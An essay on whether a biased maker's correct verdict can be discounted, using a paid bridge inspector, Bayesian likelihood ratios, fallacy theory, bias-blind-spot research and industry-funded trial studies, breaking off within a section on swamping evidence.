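# Whether a correct decision can be discounted because its maker was biased

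## What it means to discount a decision for its maker's bias

People often reject a decision because of who made it. A litigant complains that the judge owned shares in the other side's company, or a doctor ignores a drug trial because the drug's manufacturer ran it. Sometimes the decision was wrong, and the bias helps to explain why. The harder case is when the decision was right. The bias may still be a reason to reject the decision, or it may only be a reason to suspect it until somebody has checked it directly.

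For example, a builder finishes a bridge and pays an inspector to examine it. The inspector certifies the bridge as safe, and it is safe.

The inspector is the *maker* of the decision, though a maker can also be a body such as a court, or an AI system. Her *verdict* is her decision that the bridge is safe, not including her reasons and evidence for it. The *merits* are the facts and reasons that make a verdict right or wrong no matter who reached it, here the strength of the steel, the state of the foundations, and the loads the deck will carry. Her *interest* is whatever she stands to gain or lose by the verdict, here the builder's money. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to depart, in one direction, from the standard a judgment should meet, and the inspector has it if she tends to pass bridges that an honest and competent inspection would fail. An *appearance of bias* exists when the circumstances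 would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect her of bias, whether or not she is biased.

Interest is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove it. An inspector paid by the builder can still be scrupulous, and one with no stake can still favor elegant bridges. Interest is also much easier to establish than bias. Anyone can find out who paid the inspector, but showing bias requires the inspector's track record or an independent opinion of the bridge.

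### Bias as departure from a norm

The definition of bias is close to one that the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends in *Bias* (2022). He argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the idea with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that convicts an innocent man on faulty evidence has made a mistake, but if it convicts him because the judge thinks people of his race are probably guilty, the error is systematic and the court is biased.

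Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which carries a criticism, from a neutral one, as when we call a coin biased. As the philosopher Louise Antony (2022) points out, there is nothing wrong with a coin that lands more often on one face. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects that the distinction neither protects Kelly's account from counterexamples nor supports a reply to scepticism about the external world, the two purposes for which Kelly uses it. Berker also doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all. Kelly responds in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resisting the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

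A good deal of science supports the neutral side of this dispute. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes biases as assumptions that let a thinker settle on one conclusion where the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, and without an assumption like that it could not get from a flat image on the retina to a scene with depth. An inspector needs such assumptions too, since she can't see inside the steel. But people who object to the builder's money are complaining that she departs from the standard an inspector should meet, not that she makes these assumptions, and their complaint is a criticism on any of these accounts.

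Systematic error may not be enough for bias, though. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always calls the foul on the attacking player in a situation where the rules put it on the defender, and who does this to both teams equally often. His errors are systematic, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly mentions similar cases, such as systematic mistakes in long division, and replies that he is offering an explication, a concept refined for theoretical use that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks it differs too much in this case. The distinction between incompetence and bias hardly matters to a driver deciding whether to cross the bridge, because an inspector who always misreads her gauge in the bridge's favour is as poor a guide as a corrupt one. It matters more to whoever has to decide whether to punish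 the inspector or send her for training.

On Kelly's account, a biased process can produce an unbiased outcome. Public Discourse gives the example of a pollster who interviews a thousand people from one small Californian city which, unknown to him, mirrors the population of the United States. He gets a good result from a terrible method. The inspector may be right in the same way, if she would have signed the certificate whatever the state of the bridge. Or she may have looked carefully and signed the same certificate because of what she saw, without a thought for the fee.

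### Four things that discounting can mean

Discounting the inspector's verdict can mean at least four things, and people who argue about biased decisions tend to switch between them.

A driver who hears about the fee may become less confident that the bridge is safe. His doubt is about the bridge.

Suppose the law requires a bridge to open once an inspector has certified it. If the inspector was biased, the town council may refuse to treat the certificate as binding and keep the bridge closed until a different inspector has signed. The council can do this even if it privately expects the bridge to hold, because its objection is to the certificate's authority.

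A colleague may deny that the inspector *knew* the bridge was safe. She would have signed anyway, he says, so her being right was luck. He can say this after testing the bridge himself and finding nothing wrong with it. (Kelly argues that a biased person can sometimes know, so the colleague needs more than the bare fact of bias.)

Finally, the council may bar inspectors paid by builders from certifying future bridges. That decision can leave this certificate in place.

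Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the others. If the council's own engineers have load-tested the bridge, the council no longer doubts that it is safe, but it may still strike out the certificate and change the rule. Conversely, a sports crowd can be convinced that a biased referee gave a goal wrongly and still accept that the result stands.

Binding force, unlike truth, also depends on origins. A certificate binds the council because a person with the right standing issued it by the right procedure, so facts about that person and procedure bear on whether it binds. The strength of the steel doesn't depend on who inspected it. The legal scholar Charles Barzun makes the related point that when lawyers reason from authority, the history of a principle or practice is properly relevant to what they should make of it now.

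### When a charge of bias is a fallacy

Discounting the verdict in any of the four senses does not mean calling it false. Someone who concludes that the bridge is unsafe because the builder paid the inspector goes further and commits the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion solely from a claim's origin. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a listener who decides that a senator's reasons must be faulty because her idea came from a dream. On the traditional diagnosis, which Ward (2010) examines in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, such a listener confuses how someone came to hold a belief with what justifies it.

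Discounting a decision for its maker's bias resembles a circumstantial ad hominem, which attacks a view by pointing to the situation of the person who holds it, typically a conflict of interest. Some teachers of logic rule out such arguments altogether. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* argues that the decision whether to accept an argument belongs to the audience, so the arguer's conflicts of interest are a distraction.

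*Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (Aikin, 2025) explains why that is too strict. Whether an arguer's bias matters depends on what she has offered. If the inspector provides only a certificate, her word is the only support for the verdict, so a reader should ask about her competence, sincerity and fairness. A conflict of interest lowers the credit her word deserves and gives the reader a reason to look for corroboration, though it doesn't make her claim false. If she also provides her measurements and calculations, the reader can examine those, and a valid calculation is valid no matter who did it.

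In practice few arguments are so self-contained, and Aikin lists several ways the arguer's character can still matter. A long technical argument may contain steps that the reader can't check. A further fact could also overturn most everyday inferences. Young adults with book bags on a campus are probably students, unless they are wearing visitors' badges, and we rely on the arguer to mention the badges. Similarly, the inspector's calculations might be flawless but omit the one cracked weld. Someone who gains if the bridge opens, and will never drive over it, may also accept weaker evidence than the drivers would want.

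In each of these cases the charge of bias takes support away from the verdict without supplying evidence for the opposite one. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes how people sometimes infer that a belief is true because its truth best explains why anyone holds it. We rely on a certificate in the same way, because the natural explanation of an inspector's signature is that she found the bridge sound. The builder's fee suggests another explanation, which weakens the inference from her signature to the state of the bridge but gives no evidence about whether the welds are cracked.

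It's an open question how often people commit the fallacy. The logician David Hitchcock argues, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, that charges of bias made in practice are nearly always warnings, and that they would be mistakes only if people used them as proof that a position is wrong. In one of his examples, a speaker in 2005 told an audience that people with much to lose from policy changes were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock wrote to the speaker suggesting that he had meant the remark as advice to scrutinise the critics' arguments, and the speaker agreed enthusiastically. This is rather weak evidence, because Hitchcock supplied that interpretation himself, and when an audience member had asked what conclusion to draw, the speaker had talked about the critics' motives. Aikin is less optimistic about people's ability to tell a warning from a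 refutation. He expects them to find personal attacks relevant when the target is an opponent and fallacious when the target is a friend.

### Two rival answers

Suppose the town learns about the fee after the certificate has arrived. It could follow a rule of *automatic voiding* and cancel the certificate as soon as somebody shows the bias or the interest, without asking whether the bridge is safe. Or it could adopt a *rebuttable presumption* that nobody should rely on the certificate until evidence on the merits shows otherwise. The certificate would then stand if the bridge passed an independent load test.

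People can defend automatic voiding without thinking that biased makers are usually wrong and without committing the genetic fallacy, since voiding the certificate leaves the bridge uncertified but does not declare it dangerous. They worry about how the merits would be reviewed. The inspector chose what to measure and what to write down, so a review that starts from her file depends on those choices. The reviewers may have interests of their own, and a town that badly wants its bridge open will be easily satisfied. If a bought certificate survives whenever the bridge turns out to be sound, builders lose little by buying one. Another argument is that the people who will use the bridge had a fair claim to an honest inspection, which a lucky result does not satisfy. Courts automatically void decisions in some cases, including some decisions that were correct.

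On the other side, bridges are inspected to make sure they hold. Voiding a correct certificate closes a sound bridge and pays for a second inspection that will reach the same result. It also rewards people who dislike a verdict for investigating the inspector's finances instead of the steel. Nearly everyone qualified to inspect a bridge has some tie to people who build them, so a strict rule could leave the town with very few certificates. Aikin's advice to seek corroboration fits this answer, since corroborating a claim would be pointless if no evidence could make it acceptable.

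The two answers don't always conflict. Automatic voiding makes good sense as a policy about which certificates bind the council, but little sense as a policy about how confident to be, because a councillor who has just watched forty lorries cross the bridge can't make herself doubt it by adopting a rule. The answers mainly conflict over verdicts that somebody has to treat as binding or not, when an honest look at the merits is possible but has drawbacks and might itself go wrong.

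### The trouble with "correct"

The bridge in the example is safe by stipulation, so the reader knows something that people in the town may not know when the decision is made.

If the town engineer has already run her own load test and knows that the bridge is safe, the inspector's fee gives her no reason to doubt it, because her belief rests on the test. If she hasn't, she cannot argue that the certificate is correct, that the bias therefore did no harm, and that she may rely on the certificate, because the first step assumes what she is trying to find out. Ignoring a correct certificate would take her further from the truth, and relying on a wrong one may kill someone, but neither fact helps her work out whether this certificate is correct.

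So where confidence is concerned, nobody can knowingly doubt a correct verdict because of its maker's bias. An onlooker who knows more can say afterwards that the engineer doubted a correct certificate, but that doesn't count against her if her doubt was reasonable given what she knew. The inspector is even less able to appeal to correctness. If she says the money made no difference because she got the answer right, her only evidence that she got it right is the judgment under suspicion, unless she can produce something else.

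Her critics can make a similar mistake. Kelly argues that people are often rationally required to think that those who disagree with them are biased, even when they know nothing about how the others reached their views. A resident convinced the bridge is unsafe will naturally conclude that the inspector was biased. But if that conviction is his only evidence of bias, he can't cite the bias as a further reason to think the bridge unsafe. The builder's fee is more useful to him, because he can establish it without any opinion about the bridge.

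Most people who face a suspect verdict have some evidence on the merits, but not enough to settle the matter. The engineer, for example, may have walked the deck and seen no cracks. She also has a certificate from an inspector whom the builder paid, and she has to decide how much, if anything, it adds to what she saw.

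## How much a biased maker's verdict is worth as evidence

How much evidence the certificate adds to the engineer's own look at the deck depends on how often the inspector certifies safe bridges and how often she certifies unsafe ones. The builder's fee matters to the engineer only because it may have changed those two rates.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the inspector

Suppose four bridges in five are safe. Before anyone inspects a particular bridge, the *odds* that it is safe are 4 to 1, which is another way of writing a probability of 80%. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An independent inspector, who takes nothing from builders, certifies 95% of safe bridges and 10% of unsafe ones, so her certificate has a likelihood ratio of 95/10, or 9.5. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability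 on new evidence, then needs only a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

That gives 38 to 1, or about 97%. Counting bridges gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 bridges, 800 are safe, and she certifies 760 of them. The other 200 are unsafe, and she certifies 20 of those. So 760 of her 780 certified bridges are safe.

An inspector paid by the builder certifies 99% of safe bridges and 60% of unsafe ones. If the odds that a bridge is safe start at 4 to 1, her certificate, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, raises them to 6.6 to 1, or about 87%. It is still some evidence, because she rejects two in five unsafe bridges. But the drop from 97% with the independent inspector to 87% with her makes a certified bridge about five times as likely to be unsafe, roughly one in eight instead of one in 39.

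If an inspector certifies everything, her certificate has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reader who was 80% confident beforehand stays 80% confident. Total bias makes a certificate uninformative, not evidence against what was certified.

| Inspector | Certifies safe bridges | Certifies unsafe bridges | Likelihood ratio of a certificate | Probability of "safe" after a certificate | Probability of "unsafe" after a refusal |
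|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Paid by the builder | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 87% | 91% |
| Certifies everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% | (never refuses) |

The engineer has also walked the deck and seen no cracks. If a clean deck is twice as probable on a safe bridge as on an unsafe one, her odds that the bridge is safe are already 8 to 1 before she sees the paid inspector's certificate. The certificate raises them to 13.2 to 1, a probability of about 93%. This assumes that the inspector didn't also rely on a walk along the deck. If the inspector did, the certificate adds less. It can even be redundant if the engineer's own evidence is thorough enough.

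In real cases the driver doesn't know the rates, only that a fee was paid, but he can still average over the possibilities. If he thinks there is an even chance that the fee made no difference, he should expect a certificate for 97% of safe bridges and 35% of unsafe ones. A certificate should then make him about 92% confident that the bridge is safe. So a suspicion of bias that he can't prove still justifies a discount, but a smaller one than proven bias would.

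A builder might respond by buying more certificates, but the paid inspectors' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because each inspector paid by the same builder has a reason to pass the same bad bridge. If their mistakes were independent, five paid inspectors would outweigh one independent inspector, since 1.65 to the fifth power is about 12. In the extreme case, where all five always make the same mistakes, the other four certificates add nothing to the first.

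### Verdicts against interest

A refusal to certify, however, is stronger evidence from the paid inspector than from the independent one. The paid inspector refuses 1% of safe bridges and 40% of unsafe ones, so her refusal is 40 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe. The independent inspector refuses 5% of safe bridges and 90% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 18. If the odds that the bridge is unsafe start at 1 to 4, the paid inspector's refusal raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, and the independent inspector's raises them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Refusing is against the paid inspector's interest, so she rarely does it without a strong reason.

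This doesn't make her the better inspector, because in 1,000 bridges she catches 80 of the 200 unsafe ones and the independent inspector catches 180. The argument also depends on knowing which verdict benefits her. If a rival builder is paying her more to fail the bridge, failing it benefits her, even though it seems to cost her money.

Industry-funded research on drinks comes fairly close to the inspector who certifies everything. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Industry was the sole sponsor of 16 of the 35 intervention studies, and none of the 16 reported an unfavourable outcome. Seven of the other 19 did. If those seven had been distributed at random among the 35 studies, the chance that none would be solely industry-funded would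 have been less than one in a hundred. A reader therefore learns little when another solely industry-funded study reports no unfavourable outcome. An unfavourable result from such a study would be much more informative.

A certificate is evidence that a bridge is unsafe only if the inspector certifies unsafe bridges at a higher rate than safe ones, giving the certificate a likelihood ratio below 1. Ordinary favouritism doesn't produce that pattern, but extortion could. If an inspector sells certificates, most builders of sound bridges might refuse to pay her, while most builders of unsound ones pay. If she then certifies 45% of safe bridges and 90% of unsafe ones, her certificate should lower a driver's confidence that a bridge is safe from 80% to 67%.

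The choice of inspector is probably more often the bad news, because a builder who knows that his welds are poor has more reason to look for a friendly inspector. Suppose that builders of unsafe bridges hire the paid inspector 60% of the time and builders of safe bridges 20% of the time. A driver who was 80% confident that a bridge was safe should drop to 57% on learning that its builder hired her. If her usual rates hold for the bridges she gets, her certificate then raises his confidence to 69%. He ends less confident than he began, although the certificate counted in the bridge's favour. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a similar case in court. A juror who knows that a lawyer looks for experts who will help her side can sometimes discount an expert's testimony for that reason, without thinking the expert biased.

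### What has to be known before dismissing a report

Ballantyne mainly discusses what he calls debunking, in which someone starts from the premise that a person is biased about a question and concludes that there is reason to put less confidence in that person's report. He thinks the inference is fairly safe, and that people go wrong in accepting the premise. He considers four ways to establish that premise.

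One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right and she is as informed and able as I am, so only bias can explain her mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including people they recognise as their superiors. A better argument starts from overwhelming evidence. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space and still deny that the earth is round, so something must be wrong with how they respond to evidence. That inference is reasonable, but few disputes involve such decisive evidence.

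The remaining two arguments seem to apply more widely. In an example Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you leave a school music contest convinced that Kirsten played better than Aksel, and the man beside you says the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the playing, because fathers tend to misjudge their children's performances. But suppose the father is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that tends to counteract the biasing one. So to dismiss a report as biased, you need reason to believe that some factor biases judgments of this kind and that it applies to this person, and you must know of nothing that offsets it. Ballantyne suggests adding that you must have looked properly for such an offsetting factor.

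For the inspector, this means asking whether such fees lead inspectors to pass bad bridges, and whether she was paid that kind of fee. She might have collected the same amount whatever she decided. It also means asking whether anything deterred her from passing a bad bridge, such as a professional body that re-inspects a sample of her bridges and strikes off inspectors who pass bad ones.

The last argument is that one of us must be biased and I'm not, so you are. Ballantyne finds an unusually frank version in the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore sometimes discount their disagreement.

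Ballantyne doubts that people can often meet these conditions. Their theories about what biases others are rough, and in experiments they sometimes expect more bias in others than there is. They tend to explain a stranger's behaviour by his character when his situation explains it better. For example, they may think a cyclist crashed because he is reckless, when in fact he was late for an appointment. They rarely search for enlightening factors in people who disagree with them, so they are unlikely to know of any. The biasing factor may also apply to the accuser, in which case the argument discredits both sides.

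He does accept that some cases are easy, such as Aksel's father and climate researchers paid by the oil industry. An inspector on the builder's payroll seems to be another.

Ballantyne mostly discusses people who debunk an opponent in order to keep a view they already hold, and he concludes that they should hold many controversial views less confidently. His argument is less useful to someone who has no view yet and wants to know how much a report is worth as evidence. That person can assign a probability to the inspector being biased, as did the driver who thought bias as likely as not and ended at 92%, between the figures for the two inspectors. Ballantyne's doubts about whether we can detect bias are a reason to keep the probability of bias away from 100%, but not to set it at zero.

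### The bias blind spot

Much of Ballantyne's pessimism comes from psychological research on the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. He describes three sources. First, people judge themselves by introspection and others by behaviour, although introspection can't detect most biases. Second, they assume that they see the world as it is, and infer that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it did. Third, people like to think well of themselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work as above average.

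Telling people what others were thinking doesn't seem to remove the bias blind spot. When psychologists gave observers detailed reports of other participants' thoughts, and the observers believed the reports, they still attributed more bias to those participants than to themselves.

The effect looks solid, but its cause is less certain. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 1,057 American and Canadian adults in total, covering 18 biases. Participants read a short description of a bias and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they showed it and how much the average survey respondent did. In the first experiment, they gave themselves an average rating of 4.20 and others 4.73. In both experiments, participants on average rated others as more prone to every bias.

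Mandel and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that people who see less bias in themselves are right. Participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability did have slightly larger blind spots, but their lower susceptibility to the biases did not explain this. The introspection explanation had only slightly more support. Earlier work had found that people rely more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel's participants reported relying more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves, and reliance on introspection explained about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

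The third explanation is that the experiments produce the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a bias in people generally, and then rate the average respondent. Rating that respondent as biased only requires believing the description, which isn't about the participant in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, and 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, as one would expect if the description constrained only the ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues add that in the original 2002 study, people rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves, with one exception, where they rated the parent as less biased.

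This is weaker evidence for the third explanation than it first appears. The finding that more people rate others above the midpoint than rate themselves above it nearly restates the blind spot, so it does little to distinguish between the explanations. People also know more about themselves than about an average stranger, which could make self-ratings vary more for reasons unrelated to the instructions. An experiment that changed the wording of the descriptions would be a better test, but neither of these studies did that. Mandel and colleagues also cite surveys in which forensic examiners saw bias as a problem among their colleagues but much less in their own work.

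If the blind spot is largely an artefact, Ballantyne's case against people who reason from their own neutrality is somewhat weaker. His point about enlightening factors is unaffected, since people can fail to look for what offsets an opponent's bias whether or not they overrate their own fairness. If the blind spot is real outside the laboratory, people will discount other people's verdicts too readily and their own too little. What they should then do about their own reasoning is a separate question.

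### How much bias there is in industry-funded trials

Drug trials are a good place to compare how much people discount biased sources with how biased those sources are, because researchers have measured both. Manufacturers pay for many of the trials that test their products. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

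Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to be of much use. The review's searches ended in 2015. In its previous edition, the ratio for favourable results was similar, at 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

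Lundh and colleagues checked how researchers had randomised patients, concealed the allocation and followed patients up, and found no difference between sponsored studies and others. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding. The sponsors' advantage must come from something those checks don't cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several opportunities for sponsors: the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A sponsor can use the design, for example, by choosing a convenient comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even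 a well-run trial of this kind doesn't show doctors whether a competitor's drug is better.

The figure of 1.27 is a risk ratio, but the right discount depends on the likelihood ratio. The risk ratio compares how often two groups of studies come out favourable, mixing drugs that work with drugs that don't. A small excess of favourable verdicts can therefore accompany a large loss of information. Out of 1,000 bridges, the paid inspector certifies 912 and the independent one 780, a risk ratio of just 1.17, yet the likelihood ratio of a certificate is 9.5 from the independent inspector and 1.65 from the paid one.

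Sponsored trials can favour the drug more often than independent trials without being weaker evidence. Suppose that half of a set of drugs work, and that independent trials come out favourable for 80% of the working drugs and 20% of the useless ones. A favourable result then raises a reader's confidence that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that sponsored trials come out favourable 1.27 times as often. If they test the same mix of drugs and all the extra favourable results come from useless ones, a favourable sponsored trial should raise confidence only to 63%. But companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect to work. If 72.5% of the drugs in sponsored trials work, honest trials would produce the same ratio of 1.27, and a favourable result would justify about 91% confidence, compared with 80% for an independent trial.

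Lundh and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects bias. They found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs might explain good results, but they don't explain conclusions that fail to match those results, so some of the excess is probably bias. We can't tell from the review how much of it is bias, and so how large the discount should be.

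### How much readers discount

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied each trial's rigour at random, through features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rate. They also varied the funding disclosure, which named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the American public funder) or no source.

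The doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe based on them. They also rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous, believed them less and were less willing to act on them. They had the most confidence in publicly funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. They discounted industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trials were strong or weak. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, not its funding, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports.

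Their worry would be justified if the usual marks of rigour covered everything a sponsor can influence, but the Cochrane review suggests that they don't. Sponsored studies reported more favourable results even though they did as well as other studies, or better, on the standard checks. So a doctor who marks down even a large, well-blinded industry trial isn't obviously making a mistake. It would be a mistake to stop distinguishing good industry trials from bad ones, but these doctors still distinguished between them.

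Another reason to be careful with the result is that the participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosures. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the website of NEJM, which published the study, points this out. Doctors who know that their response to a sponsor's name is being watched may pay the name more attention than they would in ordinary practice.

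Two later experiments hid their purpose from participants and found a much smaller effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Some versions left out the funding, some named the company, and some also listed the authors' financial ties to it. Compared with no disclosure, naming the company raised confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and listing the authors' ties as well lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, Buffel du Vaure and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect a large effect, and the confidence interval for full disclosure extends to a drop of 1.3 points, so they could have missed a moderate discount.

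Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a fictional trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Credibility averaged 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't. The data are compatible with a drop of at most about half a point. The same psychiatrists gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, so they seem to have believed that funding can bias a trial without discounting this one for it.

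This experiment also bears on verdicts against interest. Half of the summaries reported that the new drug worked no better than an established one and had important side effects. Psychiatrists found these negative results more credible than positive ones (5.10 against 4.29), and the difference was about the same whoever had paid for the study. By the inspector's arithmetic, it should have been larger when the drug's own manufacturer had paid, because bias is especially unlikely to explain a result the sponsor didn't want. The similarity suggests that the psychiatrists distrusted positive results in general and did not take the funder into account.

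Lay readers appear to discount much more heavily. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 American students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, each from a named scientist. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an attack, which might say that the study had no control group, that the scientist had fabricated data in this study or an earlier one, that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that his degree was from a university with low standards, or that his peers thought him sloppy. Participants rated their attitude to the claim itself on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

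| Attack | Average fall in support, students | Average fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Degree from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The consulting fee did about as much damage as fraud or a serious flaw in the study, and Barnes and colleagues found no significant difference among the four attacks they compared. That looks like too large a discount for the fee, because a scientist can accept one and still do careful work, while proof that he fabricated his data destroys the study's value as evidence. But the participants had only one sentence from a scientist and one against him, with no data to examine, and Aikin thinks this is when a speaker's interests matter.

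A large fall also doesn't show that participants treated the fee as evidence *against* the claim. Someone who stops trusting a scientist completely should go back to what she thought before he spoke, and few people would have thought it likely then that foot powder prevents cancer.

The results in the bottom two rows are harder to defend. Participants reacted strongly to a scientist's possible motives, but neither a weak degree nor a reputation for sloppiness had a statistically significant effect in either experiment. Suppose a careless inspector certifies 80% of safe bridges and 40% of unsafe ones. His certificate has a likelihood ratio of 2, hardly better than the paid inspector's 1.65, so a driver has almost as much reason to worry about him as about the paid inspector.

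## How direct evidence on the merits displaces the maker's bias

The drivers, doctors and students who discounted a biased source mostly had little other evidence. The town engineer, however, can examine the bridge. She can obtain the evidence the inspector relied on or collect strong evidence of her own. Either makes the inspector's bias matter less, but the two work differently and fail in different ways.

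### Screening off: holding the evidence behind the verdict

Suppose the paid inspector bases her decision on one measurement, how far the deck sags under a loaded lorry. The sag is within limits on 98% of safe bridges and 20% of unsafe ones. She certifies every bridge that is within limits and, because of her fee, half of those that aren't. She therefore certifies 99% of safe bridges and 60% of unsafe ones, the same rates as before, and a driver who sees only her certificate should be 87% confident that the bridge is safe.

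Now the engineer obtains the measurement. If the sag is within limits, her confidence rises from 80% to 95%. Learning that the inspector also signed changes nothing, because the inspector always signs in that case. If the sag is over the limit, the engineer's confidence falls to 9%, and it stays at 9% when she learns that the inspector signed, since the inspector signs half of these whether the bridge is safe or not. The certificate was informative to the driver only because it hinted at the measurement. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

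P(safe | measurement, certificate) = P(safe | measurement)

This is called *screening off*, where one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant because the second bears on the claim only through the first. Once the engineer has the measurement, the inspector's certificate no longer matters, and neither does her bias. The engineer would still be 95% confident if an honest inspector had signed on the basis of the same measurement.

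Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, applies the idea to experts in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. His example of screening off is a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise this to 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer makes a difference. Yudkowsky thinks arguments similarly link expert opinion to the truth. True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments, so a listener who has the whole argument has very little left to learn from the expert's reputation. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a claim about rocks without arguing for it, the geologist deserves far more trust. If they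 then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

The verdict does not screen off the evidence. If the engineer has only the certificate, she still doesn't know whether the sag was within limits, and her confidence should be 95% if it was and 9% if it wasn't. Once she has the measurement, the signature adds no information.

Yudkowsky accepts that in practice a listener never stops relying on authority. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. A more serious objection is that the arguments people give are often a small part of what convinced them. An experienced inspector may dislike the sound a deck makes without being able to say why. Her file is then incomplete, and the engineer can learn something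 from her signature that isn't in the file. This is a better reason to trust an independent inspector than a paid one, because a fee could most easily influence an impression that nobody can check.

The signature can also help correct for the engineer's own mistakes. If she misreads one record in twenty, a sag she reads as within limits justifies only 94.2% confidence. The paid inspector's certificate raises that to 94.7%, and a certificate from someone who signs only when the sag is within limits raises it to 95.1%. So screening off is exact only for an examiner who never misreads the evidence, but the remaining effect is tiny for a fairly careful one.

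### Swamping: collecting stronger evidence

Even if the engineer never sees the inspector's file, she can test the bridge by parking a row of heavy lorries on the deck. Suppose every safe bridge passes this load test and 2% of unsafe ones do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 50, compared with 1.65 for a certificate from the paid inspector and 9.5 for one from the independent inspector.

| Certificate | Probability of "safe" before the load test | Probability of "safe" after a pass | Chance that the bridge is unsafe after a pass |
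|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.5% | 1 in 201 |
| From the paid inspector | 87% | 99.7% | 1 in 331 |
| From the independent inspector | 97% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,901 |

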